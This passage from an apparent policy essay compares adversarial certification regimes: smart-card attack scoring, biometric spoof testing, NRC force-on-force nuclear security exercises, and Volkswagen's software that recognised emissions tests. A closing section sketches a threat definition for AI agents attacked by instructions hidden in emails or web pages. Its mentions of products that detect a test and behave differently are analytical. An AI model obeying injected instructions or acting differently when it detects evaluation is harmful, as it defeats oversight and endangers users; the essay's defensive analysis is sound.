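A product can therefore be certified despite known attacks, provided they are hard enough to carry out. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit.

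Laboratories also don't have to finish every attack. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, so a laboratory that scores an attack at over four months is extrapolating. It must support that figure with measurements. To save the laboratory time, the maker may supply samples with some protections switched off or with keys the laboratory already knows. An attacker would find such samples hard to get, so using them can add as many as 9 points to the score. The laboratory normally scores the attack with and without them and takes the lower total.

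An attack's score can fall over time. While a technique is new, laboratories count the time and skill that went into developing it. They stop counting these after a date set by the certification bodies, so the same attack on the same card earns fewer points. Tools also get cheaper. The table classes them by price, with boundaries at €10,000 and €200,000, and when a tool's price drops below a boundary, every attack that depends on it scores lower.

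### How laboratories stay in step

The redesigned card scored exactly 31. If a second laboratory thinks a proficient attacker could follow the instructions, the score for exploitation expertise falls from 4 points to 2, the total becomes 29 and the card fails at AVA_VAN.5. ENISA defines an expert as someone who can adapt a complex attack, and a proficient attacker as someone who can follow a procedure and adjust the settings. The laboratory decides in unclear cases.

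Several arrangements limit such disagreements. Chipmakers, laboratories and certification bodies maintain a shared list of nine families of attack, including laser attacks, measurements of a chip's power use and attacks on its random number generator. Every evaluation must consider the whole list, but the laboratory and the certification body agree on which attacks to carry out. The public version only outlines the attacks, while certification bodies hold the details and worked examples of scoring.

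The European Union now runs this system through its Common Criteria-based certification scheme, the EUCC, which replaced an agreement among national certification bodies. A group of national authorities endorses each new version of the scoring guide, which becomes binding when the European Commission lists it in the scheme's regulation. A rating of a laser attack can therefore have legal force even though it rests partly on opinion. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* gives the version of 16 December 2025 as the applicable one.

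Nobody seems to have published how often two laboratories give the same chip the same rating. The closest evidence comes from France, where the cybersecurity agency ANSSI sets its licensed laboratories a yearly challenge. *Inter-CESTI* (ANSSI, Amossys and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 round, in which ten laboratories attacked WooKey, an encrypted storage device designed by ANSSI, under a French national scheme rather than the Common Criteria. ANSSI wanted to test their skills, so it gave software specialists mostly hardware attacks and hardware specialists more software attacks. Several teams attacked the program that starts the device, using voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses or mathematical analysis. Because the tasks differed, the results don't show how often laboratories would agree on a rating.

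One result does show where laboratories could disagree. A laboratory spent four days picking up radio signals that the device gave off while someone typed a PIN. It showed that signals leaked but didn't recover a PIN. It concluded that completing the attack would take more effort than the product had to withstand, partly because no public tool could decode the signals. The team had little experience with this kind of attack, and a laboratory with a radio specialist might have reached the opposite verdict. A public decoder would also make the attack easier.

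### Flaws found after certification

In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and other institutions found that certified software on chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to block the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a security token by measuring the electromagnetic signals from its Infineon chip. The flaw he exploited had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

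Attacks that measure a chip's emissions are on the shared list, so laboratories knew to look for this kind of flaw. Their evaluations agreed, but all missed the flaw. The evaluations were probably far from independent, since they covered successive chips from one maker. A laboratory evaluating a card built on a certified chip also normally relies on the chip's certificate, so a missed flaw passes into every product that uses the chip.

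Quarkslab's *How a security anomaly was accidentally found in an EAL6 JavaCard* is about a card certified at the second highest of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels. Quarkslab was one of the ten laboratories in the WooKey challenge.

A product can be broken later even if its certificate was correct, because even at AVA_VAN.5 a certified product may be vulnerable to attacks that score 31 points or more. Scoring the new attack shows whether it falls below that threshold. Eurosmart (2022), which represents the smart-card industry, describes such a reassessment in the draft EUCC rules.

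### Judgement in the form of numbers

Critics can fairly object that the table makes opinions look like measurements, because a total of 31 looks exact but is a sum of people's estimates. The table also treats two extra points for expertise as equivalent to two for equipment, and it is based on the smart-card industry's experience of evaluations, not on a study of what real criminals can do.

A scored rating is much easier to challenge than an expert's declaration that a card is "secure enough", because the laboratory has to justify each factor in the table in writing. If the maker thinks that an attack needs an expert, it can contest that one entry. If the two can't agree, the certification body decides, and it can compare the entry with earlier cases. If the maker disputes an extrapolation that the laboratory considers sound, the laboratory has to do more testing.

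This is a good defence of the table as a way to organise judgement, but the right to object belongs to the maker, who has reason to contest a score only when it is too low. The people who will carry the card have no say, so the certification body has to challenge scores that are too high. The system would also have difficulty meeting the Sixth Circuit's definition of an objective test.

### Counting fakes by type

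A presentation attack shows a sensor something false, such as a photograph held up to a phone or a gelatine fingerprint. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, standardises how laboratories test for such attacks and report the results. Its main error rates, two of which Busch (2024) sets out in teaching slides, are these:

- **APCER** is the share of fakes of one type that the detector classes as genuine.
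- **BPCER** is the share of genuine attempts that the detector classes as fakes. Without it, a detector that rejected everybody would look perfect.
- **IAPAR** is the share of fakes of one type that the whole system accepts, which means that the fake must pass as real and also match the victim.

A type, or "species" in the standard, is a narrow group of fakes made in the same way from different people. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) counts gelatine fingers made from two recipes as two types, and does the same for photographs from two models of printer. The FIDO Alliance, which publishes these requirements, is an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords and certifies biometric products that accredited laboratories have tested.

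It sorts fakes into three levels by effort, using factors adapted from Common Criteria scoring.

| Level | Effort | Examples for faces | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day, no skill, ordinary equipment | Printed photo, photo on a phone, simple deepfake made from one photo | 6 |
| B | Under a week, some skill | Paper mask, video, simple deepfake made from several images or a video | 8 |
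| C | Over a week, an expert, special equipment | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | None |

The laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one fake of each type for each person, for a total of 210 fakes. It tries every fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 overall. For phones and similar devices, the lower grades allow the system to accept up to 15% of the attempts with any type, or 22 out of 150. The higher grades allow up to 7%, or 10 out of 150. Remote identity checks, in which a customer sends a selfie and a photo of a passport, must meet the 7% limit for each type and a 4% limit overall.

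Suppose a face system is tested with 150 attempts for each of 14 types of fake. It rejects every fake of 13 types but accepts 60 of the attempts with a paper mask. Its average is 60 out of 2,100, or 2.9%, which would satisfy the overall limit. But a thief who knows about the weakness would use a paper mask and get in 40% of the time. The separate limit for each type prevents such a system from passing. Researchers describe a similar gap in Biometric Update's *Work remains on fingerprint biometric presentation attack detection despite promising stats*, where detectors are much weaker against transparent overlays than against whole fake fingers.

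### How reproducible is a FIDO result?

The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to check the quality of a fake before using it, for instance by confirming that it fools a similar system with no fake detection. Like the calibration of a crash dummy, this check makes the test more reliable, because it prevents a system from passing easily when a mask is badly made. The Alliance's secretariat must also ensure that different laboratories' fakes are "relatively equivalent", though the requirements give no measure of equivalence.

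The test is partly adaptive, because the laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B types to the product's technology. But the laboratory also has to give the maker its recipes well in advance, so the maker can prepare for them.

Chance alone can still change the verdict. Suppose a phone accepts 4% of attempts with each type of fake, and the attempts are independent. It has a 96% chance of accepting no more than 10 of 150 attempts for any one type, but only a 57% chance of doing so for all 14 types. Two laboratories testing it would reach opposite verdicts about 49% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, the phone would have to accept no more than about 2.8% of attempts with each type. Ten attempts with the same mask are not independent, so results probably vary more than this.

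For this reason, the FIDO Alliance expects makers to aim well below the limits. The Ninth Circuit treated a similar need for a safety margin as a flaw in NHTSA's truck-braking test, but FIDO certification is voluntary, so makers have less reason to object.

The document also gives conflicting limits on the rate of accepting the wrong person. For the grade called BioLevel 1+, the limit is 0.01% in a table but 1% in the text. For BioLevel 2, it is 1% in the table and 0.01% in the text. The table is probably right, because the BioLevel 2 test uses only 25 people, too few to demonstrate a rate of 0.01%. A maker that failed under the table could still cite the text to dispute the result.

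Other testers set different pass marks because ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't prescribe one. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), by the American laboratory iBeta, says that a system could let through no more than 1% of fakes to pass iBeta's Level 2 test. That test used five types of fake, typically including silicone or latex masks. The FIDO Alliance puts silicone masks in Level C and doesn't test them. A buyer comparing two certificates has to know which scheme issued each one.

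### From an error rate to a break-in

The 0.01% limit applies to strangers who present their own face or finger without trying to cheat. Even at the highest grade, the same product is allowed to accept 7% of a given type of fake, 700 times the rate for strangers, so a certifier who looked only at ordinary errors would learn almost nothing about attacks.

The 7% applies to a single try, but a remote identity check may allow five. If the tries were independent, a fake with a 7% chance each time would succeed at least once in 30% of cases. At the 15% allowed for lower-grade devices, that figure would be 56%. The FIDO Alliance recommends turning off limits on the number of tries during testing, which makes the single-try rate easier to measure but leaves the buyer to calculate the risk over several tries.

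The tests also cover only attacks made through the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the software. The FIDO Alliance requires makers of remote identity checks to document their protections against this, and the laboratory reviews the documents but does not have to attempt an attack. One test laboratory's representative, quoted in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* (2026), regards injection as the industry's main fear and calls the detection of physical fakes "fairly mature". Schuckers (2025) is less satisfied with that detection and describes the problem as unsolved.

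iBeta began offering tests for injection attacks in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), and an international standard should follow in 2027. In a working draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the verdict depends on finding weaknesses, exploiting them and rating the attack, much as it does for smart cards. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that IT security testers ask "did I get in or not?", while biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

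Success rates and attack scores suit different kinds of attack. A success rate is informative when a fake is cheap to make and its result varies from one try to the next. Once someone has written a program that reliably injects a video, the success rate is close to 100%, and it is more useful to score how hard the program was to write. Certifiers can also combine the two methods. The ISO/IEC (2020) standard for biometric products includes minimum test sizes, maximum error rates and attack scoring.

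### What would have to change for a car

The smart-card table would be a harsh standard for driverless cars. An expert with a computer and a printer might need less than a month to develop a sticker that hides a stop sign from a car's camera. That scores 9 points: 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Anyone could then print the file and put up the sticker within an hour, which adds only 2 points, for ordinary equipment. The total of 11 is below the lowest band, so a car that the sticker fooled would fail at every level.

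The table measures the attacker's effort, not the harm. An attacker who breaks one bank card can usually empty one account, but a sticker on a road sign can affect every passing car of the same model. ENISA makes a limited allowance for attacks that spread. If the laboratory extracts a master key shared by all cards, the attack earns no points for exploitation. A table for cars would need to include how many vehicles one attack can reach and how severe the harm can be.

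An adapted table would also need a factor for the risk of being caught. A thief can work on a stolen card in private, whereas someone altering a sign may have only a few minutes. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) provides a precedent for this change, since it includes such a factor, the "window of opportunity", for another class of product.

Software updates are a bigger problem. Three person-months of testing is reasonable for a chip that stays the same for years, but not for a car whose software may change every few weeks. Eurosmart notes that card makers already renew their certificates several times in a product's life. For systems that learn from each use, the FIDO Alliance has the laboratory switch off the learning before the test, so the certificate describes a frozen version. A working draft of CEN's *European requirements for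 biometric products* has a separate section on the "continual improvement" of products based on machine learning. Cars could undergo a short fixed test that includes a few standard attacks after each update, and a full search only after major changes.

The open road is even harder to deal with. A laboratory controls everything that reaches a smart card, and the card can protect itself by shutting down when it detects the wrong voltage or a flash of light. A phone can ask for a PIN when it can't confirm a face. Refusing does little harm in either case, and the FIDO Alliance counts a refusal to read a fake as a success for the product. But a car that stops suddenly on a motorway whenever it detects something suspicious creates a new danger, so its test would have to penalise false alarms much more heavily.

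Cars also face a far wider range of attacks. Fourteen types of fake cover a fair share of what an ordinary thief might hold up to a phone. An attacker could interfere with road signs, lane markings, or a car's cameras, radar, satellite positioning or maps, or could drive badly in front of it. Each of these would need its own attack types and quality checks. A workable scheme might borrow from both regimes, with a minimum list of attacks for every car, some attacks that the laboratory devises for each model, and a certification body to settle disputes over scores. It would also have to state which attacker a car must withstand, as nuclear regulators do in law.

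## Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, sends mock attackers to each one every three years. They carry laser guns and try to reach the safety equipment and simulate its destruction, while the plant's own guards try to stop them. These "force-on-force" exercises are adaptive. Each side reacts to the other, so no exercise can be repeated exactly. The NRC has still built legal rules around them by defining the attacker in its regulations and grading every exercise on the same scale. In April 2026 it decided to drop the grades and, after 2028, to let the plants' operators run the exercises.

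### An adversary set by regulation

The design basis threat is the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the threat covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. Every power plant must withstand a version of the threat that involves sabotage. Two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also withstand a version that involves theft.

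The design basis threat has been in federal regulations, at section 73.1 of Title 10, since 1979. The NRC revised it by order in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the agency what to consider in revising it further. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* put requirements similar to those in the 2003 order into a general rule in 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, that rule assumes that attackers may form several teams and enter from several points.

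The public knows little more than that. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, describes a "well-trained and dedicated paramilitary force" with automatic weapons and explosives in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*. The NRC's *Security Enhancements* confirms that the details are secret and based on assessments of how terrorist groups operate. Plant operators know the details because they have to design their defences around them. The secrecy is therefore meant to keep the details from real attackers, and an operator is in much the same position as a carmaker that knows the range of NHTSA's test speeds. The guards don't know which attack they will face, and NRC (2013) called the attack plan a "closely guarded secret".

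Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threat is severe enough. Congress has two partial substitutes for public scrutiny. The NRC must send it a classified version of each year's results, and GAO, its auditor, can examine the programme. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) identified three aspects of the NRC's security inspections that hindered effective oversight.

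The specified threat also limits what an operator has to defend against. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, points out that the NRC never required defences against jet or drone attacks. A plant can pass every exercise and still be exposed to both. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, and has criticised the NRC's security programme for more than 20 years.

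### From planning week to verdict

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results (quoted in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, 2026).

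A background document attached to those recommendations sets out how the NRC has run an inspection:

1. **Planning week.** Inspectors tour the plant, study its written defence strategy and talk through possible attacks on a model of the site. They then write the scenario, with advice from the military's Special Operations Command.
2. **Preparation.** For two weeks the mock attackers work out and rehearse their mission. The operator receives the approved plan so that it can prepare instructions for the controllers, who referee the exercise. It may object that the attack is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat.
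3. **Exercise week.** The attack takes place, with lasers and blanks in place of bullets. A separate shift of guards protects the real plant throughout.

Because of the second step, some of the operator's staff know the plan in advance, so the test depends on them keeping it secret from the guards taking part.

The verdict depends on a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

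| Verdict | What happened in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set but not all of it |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" the whole target set |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal prevented a reliable verdict |

The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process*, in effect since January 2026, no longer lists the marginal verdict.

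An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards stop the attackers, if they do so by methods that are not in the plant's strategy or their own training. Next year's guards will have the same strategy but may be less talented, so discounting these wins makes the verdict more useful, though it seems harsh on guards who improvise well.

### Three years of results

The NRC's annual reports to Congress give the number of exercises that received each verdict. The NRC reported 35 exercises for 2023. *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* gives the figures for 2024, and *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives those for 2025.

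| Year | Inspections | Exercises | Effective | Marginal | Ineffective | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 18 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Three more exercises were due in 2025, but bad weather stopped two and a lapse in government funding stopped the third. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

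Plants did much worse in the 1990s. Lyman reports that by 1998 the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, or 47%, even though owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year. The table shows three ineffective exercises in 55 inspections, which supports the lower end of that range. The two periods used different tests, but the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after 2001, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the better results.

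These figures give a more precise estimate of the industry's average failure rate than of any one plant's. The attackers won 3 of the 101 exercises that had a determinate result. If the exercises were independent, the average failure rate would be below about 7.5% with 95% confidence, for attacks like those the inspectors chose. For a single plant that passes two exercises, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 78% at the same confidence level, or 95% if the plant has passed only one.

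Every ineffective exercise since 2018 has led to a "Green" finding, the lowest of four grades, which means "very low" significance, even though the attackers simulated enough damage to melt the core. Under the January 2026 rules, the NRC also had to review the operator's corrections and run another exercise. The NRC can fine an operator, suspend its licence or order the plant to shut down, but an ineffective exercise does not trigger these powers by itself.

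NRC staff argue that simulations and pauses during an exercise can distort the result. This is a good reason not to fine an operator over one lost exercise, but a weaker reason to fix the grade in advance regardless of what went wrong. Inspectors can, however, grade other deficiencies separately and more severely.

### Enforcing a contest that nobody can repeat

If a plant's guards would stop 80% of the attacks that inspectors might reasonably choose, two independent exercises would produce opposite verdicts 32% of the time. The weather, the target, the route and the decisions of dozens of people all vary from one exercise to the next.

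The NRC also applies the same design basis threat to every plant and the same verdict definitions to every defending force. The attackers come from standing teams, so a plant doesn't face trained specialists one year and novices the next. The laser equipment that simulates gunfire meets a common standard for calibration and maintenance, just as crash dummies meet the standard in Part 572.

These controls make exercises comparable, but they fall well short of the Sixth Circuit's demand for identical results under identical conditions. The NRC can manage without such results because Section 170D requires realism and does not mention repeatability, and because the agency mainly enforces a duty to correct what went wrong. If the guards lost because one of them had poor instructions, inspectors can read those instructions and check the new ones without staging the attack again. An operator needs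 its licence to keep operating, so the NRC can get the correction made without having to win a recall case.

An unrepeatable test is tolerable partly because failing it has mild consequences. A carmaker could accept such a test if failure led to a software fix, but it would be far less willing to lose the right to sell a model over a test it might pass the following week.

### Notice, realism, attackers and cost

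Operators know the date of an exercise in advance and can prepare for it. A surprise exercise would be dangerous because guards with live ammunition might mistake the mock attackers for real ones, and the operator also needs time to arrange the second shift. The NRC therefore announces the date but keeps the attack plan secret. This is a reasonable compromise, but a pass only shows how the guards perform when they expect an attack. The same problem arises with products that recognise a test. From 2027 operators will have longer to prepare, because the gap between the two weeks on site will grow from two weeks to three.

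Critics within the industry complain that the mock attacks are artificial. Some tactics are so hard to simulate that they have produced indeterminate results, and NRC staff plan to stop testing them in exercises and look for such weaknesses in other inspections. This will make the verdicts more consistent, but part of the threat will no longer be tested live. The NRC still calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack. Its staff report that the exercises continue to expose weaknesses that don't show up in written plans, even at plants that have been through several earlier inspections.

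The mock attackers have a conflict of interest. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two teams, and Entergy and NextEra, which own nuclear plants, manage the other. An attacker whose employer answers to the industry has a reason not to try too hard. The NRC replies that its inspectors and the military advisers supervise the teams, and that it supplies the laser equipment and writes the scenarios itself. Its control of the scenarios is probably the most important safeguard, because even a motivated team can't do much with a weak plan.

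Cost is the industry's main complaint. NRC staff estimated that an inspection under the old procedure took 393 hours of inspectors' time, not counting the operator's expenses. They proposed letting operators write the detailed scenario, while the NRC would choose the targets and the main features of the attack and approve the result. This would save 64 hours per inspection, or about 1,100 hours a year at 17 plants a year. That is little more than half of one inspector's working year, a small saving for giving up much of the most important safeguard. The staff also hoped that operators would learn more from tests they had helped to design, but acknowledged that the quality of the scenarios might vary and that the public might doubt the tests' independence.

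### Handing the exercises to the operators

An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. The NRC then cut its own exercises from two per inspection to one, starting in January 2026, and planned to observe one of the operator's exercises more closely. In February its staff proposed going back to two, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack.

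The commissioners decided in April, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), to keep one exercise, give operators a larger part in writing scenarios and describe outcomes in a new way, as lessons to learn and weaknesses to correct. After the current three-year cycle, the operator will conduct one exercise and the NRC will only observe it. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out its own drills by 2028. The NRC's latest report to Congress places the change after the 2026–2028 cycle, which suggests that 2029 will be the first year without NRC drills.

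The staff's plan drops the terms "effective" and "ineffective", and losing an exercise will no longer lead to a finding. The staff say the terms encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. But the annual report will no longer give formal outcomes, so the public will lose the only figures that show whether plants are getting better or worse.

The NRC's three safeguards against conflicts of interest do not currently apply when it observes an operator's own exercise. The operator could supply the attackers, the equipment and the scenario unless the transition plan, due by June 2028, adds replacement safeguards. When the industry proposed a similar arrangement before 2001, the head of the NRC's testing team, David Orrik, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

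Lyman considers the change legally dubious. Section 170D requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations, but the passage its staff quote does not specify who must run the exercise within them, so observation might be enough. The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest looks harder to meet. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the staff's February package, but that package did not include the switch to observation.

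The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the wider overhaul of security inspections on the grounds that it keeps the same basic goals while using about half the resources. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, though the agency will have less independent evidence of a decline.

Staff are also considering a scoring system that the industry is developing to cap the difficulty of a scenario. Smart-card laboratories score attacks too, and a common scale could prevent one plant from facing a much harder test than another. The weakness is that the industry is drafting the scale that would be used to test its own plants.

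In June the NRC proposed further changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Operators would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year. The proposal would also remove the required minimum of ten armed responders. Plants would have to prevent a radiation release above a set dose, rather than core damage. Lyman objects that a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island's in 1979 would then not count as sabotage. The NRC answers that existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, and that the new wording suits reactors without a conventional core. It expects the package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

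### A design basis threat for a car or an AI agent

An authority that wanted to adopt the idea would need information about real attackers, the legal power to bind manufacturers, and enough independence to define a threat that is expensive to defend against. The NRC has regular contact with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. NHTSA has crash reports, and the authorities that apply UN Regulation 155 receive manufacturers' yearly reports on new attacks, but both would probably need help from the police, insurers and security researchers.

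For a driverless car, the authority might define the threat as two people who have practised on the same model and have €1,000 of equipment, ten minutes at the roadside and no inside help. To justify those numbers, it would have to know who attacks cars, what they want, how long they can work undisturbed and how many vehicles one attack can affect. It would also have to decide which attacks to leave to the police. A maker can reasonably be expected to protect a car against an altered road sign, but perhaps not against a lorry deliberately driven into it.

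An attacker can target an AI agent remotely by hiding instructions in an email or a web page, try again thousands of times at little cost, and practise on the same model beforehand. The definition of the threat would therefore have to specify which messages and files the attacker can write, how many attempts to allow, and how much the attacker knows about the system. The authority could also adapt the target set by listing the smallest combinations of permissions that would allow serious harm, such as permission to both read private files and send messages to strangers.

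No single body is likely to know all this. Developers see attacks on their own services, intelligence agencies track hostile states, and the companies that use an agent know what it can reach. A government body that could require all of them to report would be the most plausible author.

Keeping the details of the threat secret would be harder for the authority than for the NRC, which shares them with the operators of a little over 50 plants. Thousands of companies build or use AI agents, and a secret that all of them needed would soon leak. The authority could publish the full description of the threat and hide only the test cases, replacing them as they became known. It would also have to revise the description much more often than the NRC does, because a new way to manipulate an agent can spread online within days.

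## Diesel cars that recognised the emissions test

For decades, carmakers knew in advance what the official emissions test would involve, second by second. A laboratory makes a test repeatable by fixing its conditions, and a product with sensors can detect those conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in Volkswagen diesel cars that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute city air, at up to 40 times the American standard. The European Union now also tests cars on public roads. No two trips are alike, so it has had to find a way to enforce a test that nobody can repeat exactly.

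### What the software could detect

In the laboratory, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed speed schedule and instruments analyse the exhaust. The American schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and never exceeds 91 km/h. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the EU began to replace in 2017, lasts 1,180 seconds.

Suppose an ordinary trip has a 50% chance of closely matching the test's speed schedule in each ten-second interval, independently of the other intervals. The chance that it matches for five minutes, or 30 intervals, is 0.5³⁰, about one in a billion. Software that compares the car's speed with the schedule can therefore detect a test with near certainty long before the test ends.

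The EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 concerned four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). According to the notice, the cars' software used signals including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the engine ran on settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, the rollers used in the test. At other times it ran on a "road calibration" that weakened the NOx controls.

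Those controls had drawbacks for the driver. Some of the cars had a trap that stored NOx, and the engine had to burn extra fuel to clear it. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to break the NOx down, and the urea tank had to be refilled.

Software like this can err on the side of assuming a test, because mistaking an ordinary trip for one only makes the car run clean for a while. If the software misses a real test, the maker may lose its approval.

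### Three cars in California

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports exhaust measurements from three diesel cars on Californian roads. A team from West Virginia University did the tests for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The ICCT awarded the team about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team put a portable analyser in each car and drove up to five set routes, usually twice. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre.

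| Route | Car A, multiple of limit | Car B, multiple of limit | Car C, multiple of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

In the Californian regulator's laboratory, Car A emitted about half the limit and Car B a little over a third. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. Car C came from another maker.

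The road and laboratory figures are not perfectly comparable. With its equipment and two people on board, Car A weighed about 150 kg more than the weight used in the laboratory test, and the roads had hills. But the road tests began with a warm engine, which should reduce NOx, and a modest extra load can't explain a factor of 35. Car B also drove nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its emission controls could work outside a laboratory.

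Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. Their possible explanations for Car B's high emissions included a catalyst that was too small and a setting that saved urea. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after American regulators made it clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. The regulators could use their power to withhold approval to get an explanation that further road tests could not have provided, because exhaust measurements don't show why a car's emissions are high.

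### Where tuning ends and cheating begins

A car can pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory even if it has no software that recognises a test. According to Thompson and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found that European diesels certified to standards from Euro 3 to Euro 5 exceeded their NOx limits by an average factor of 4 to 7 on the centre's test routes.

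One reason is that the laboratory schedules were gentle. Engineers compare routes by their relative positive acceleration (RPA), which measures how much a car speeds up for each kilometre it travels:

$$\text{RPA} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i v_i\,a_i^{+}\,\Delta t$$

Here *d* is the distance, *v* the speed, *a*⁺ the acceleration whenever the car is speeding up, and Δ*t* the length of each time step. A car that accelerates from standstill to 50 km/h once per kilometre has an RPA of about 0.1 m/s². The NEDC averages 0.15 and the FTP-75 0.23, while the Californian routes averaged 0.24 to 0.33. A maker who tunes an engine for the NEDC has little reason to control NOx during harder acceleration.

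American and European law both ban defeat devices, roughly defined as features that weaken the emissions controls in conditions that drivers normally meet. Both make exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. Fitting a catalyst that can't cope with steep hills is not necessarily illegal, but using software to recognise a test and switch off a good catalyst the rest of the time is. Software that weakens the controls in cold weather, supposedly to protect the engine, is a less clear case. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Volkswagen software that kept one control fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. It held that a maker cannot rely on the engine-protection exception for a feature that would operate for most of the year.

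A tester can check whether a car recognises the emissions test by repeating the laboratory schedule with one irrelevant detail changed, such as turning the steering wheel. If NOx rises sharply, the maker will struggle to justify the increase as necessary to protect the engine. A week after its notice, the EPA told makers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel.

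### A trip instead of a schedule

Work on Europe's road test began before the Volkswagen scandal, although the test is often described as a response to it. European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) traces the work to a working group set up in January 2011. Its members already had evidence of the problem. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and all but one of the organisations that supplied its European data were stakeholders in the group.

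The group considered two main options: random speed schedules in the laboratory and road tests with portable instruments. A random schedule would have removed one of the clues that Volkswagen's software used, but the software could still have detected that the steering wheel was not moving. European Commission (2017) describes the choice of portable instruments and "not-to-exceed" limits, which apply throughout a defined range of driving conditions.

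The result was the real driving emissions (RDE) test, which supplements the laboratory test. It sets limits on what counts as a valid trip instead of prescribing a fixed driving schedule.

| Condition | Laboratory test (NEDC) | Road test (RDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,180 seconds | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Route | Rollers | Public roads in town, in the country and on a motorway |
| Speed | Same schedule every time | Depends on traffic and the driver |
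| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | −7 to 35°C, with an allowance at the extremes |
| Hills | None | Up to 1,300 metres above sea level, with at most 1,200 metres of climbing per 100 km |

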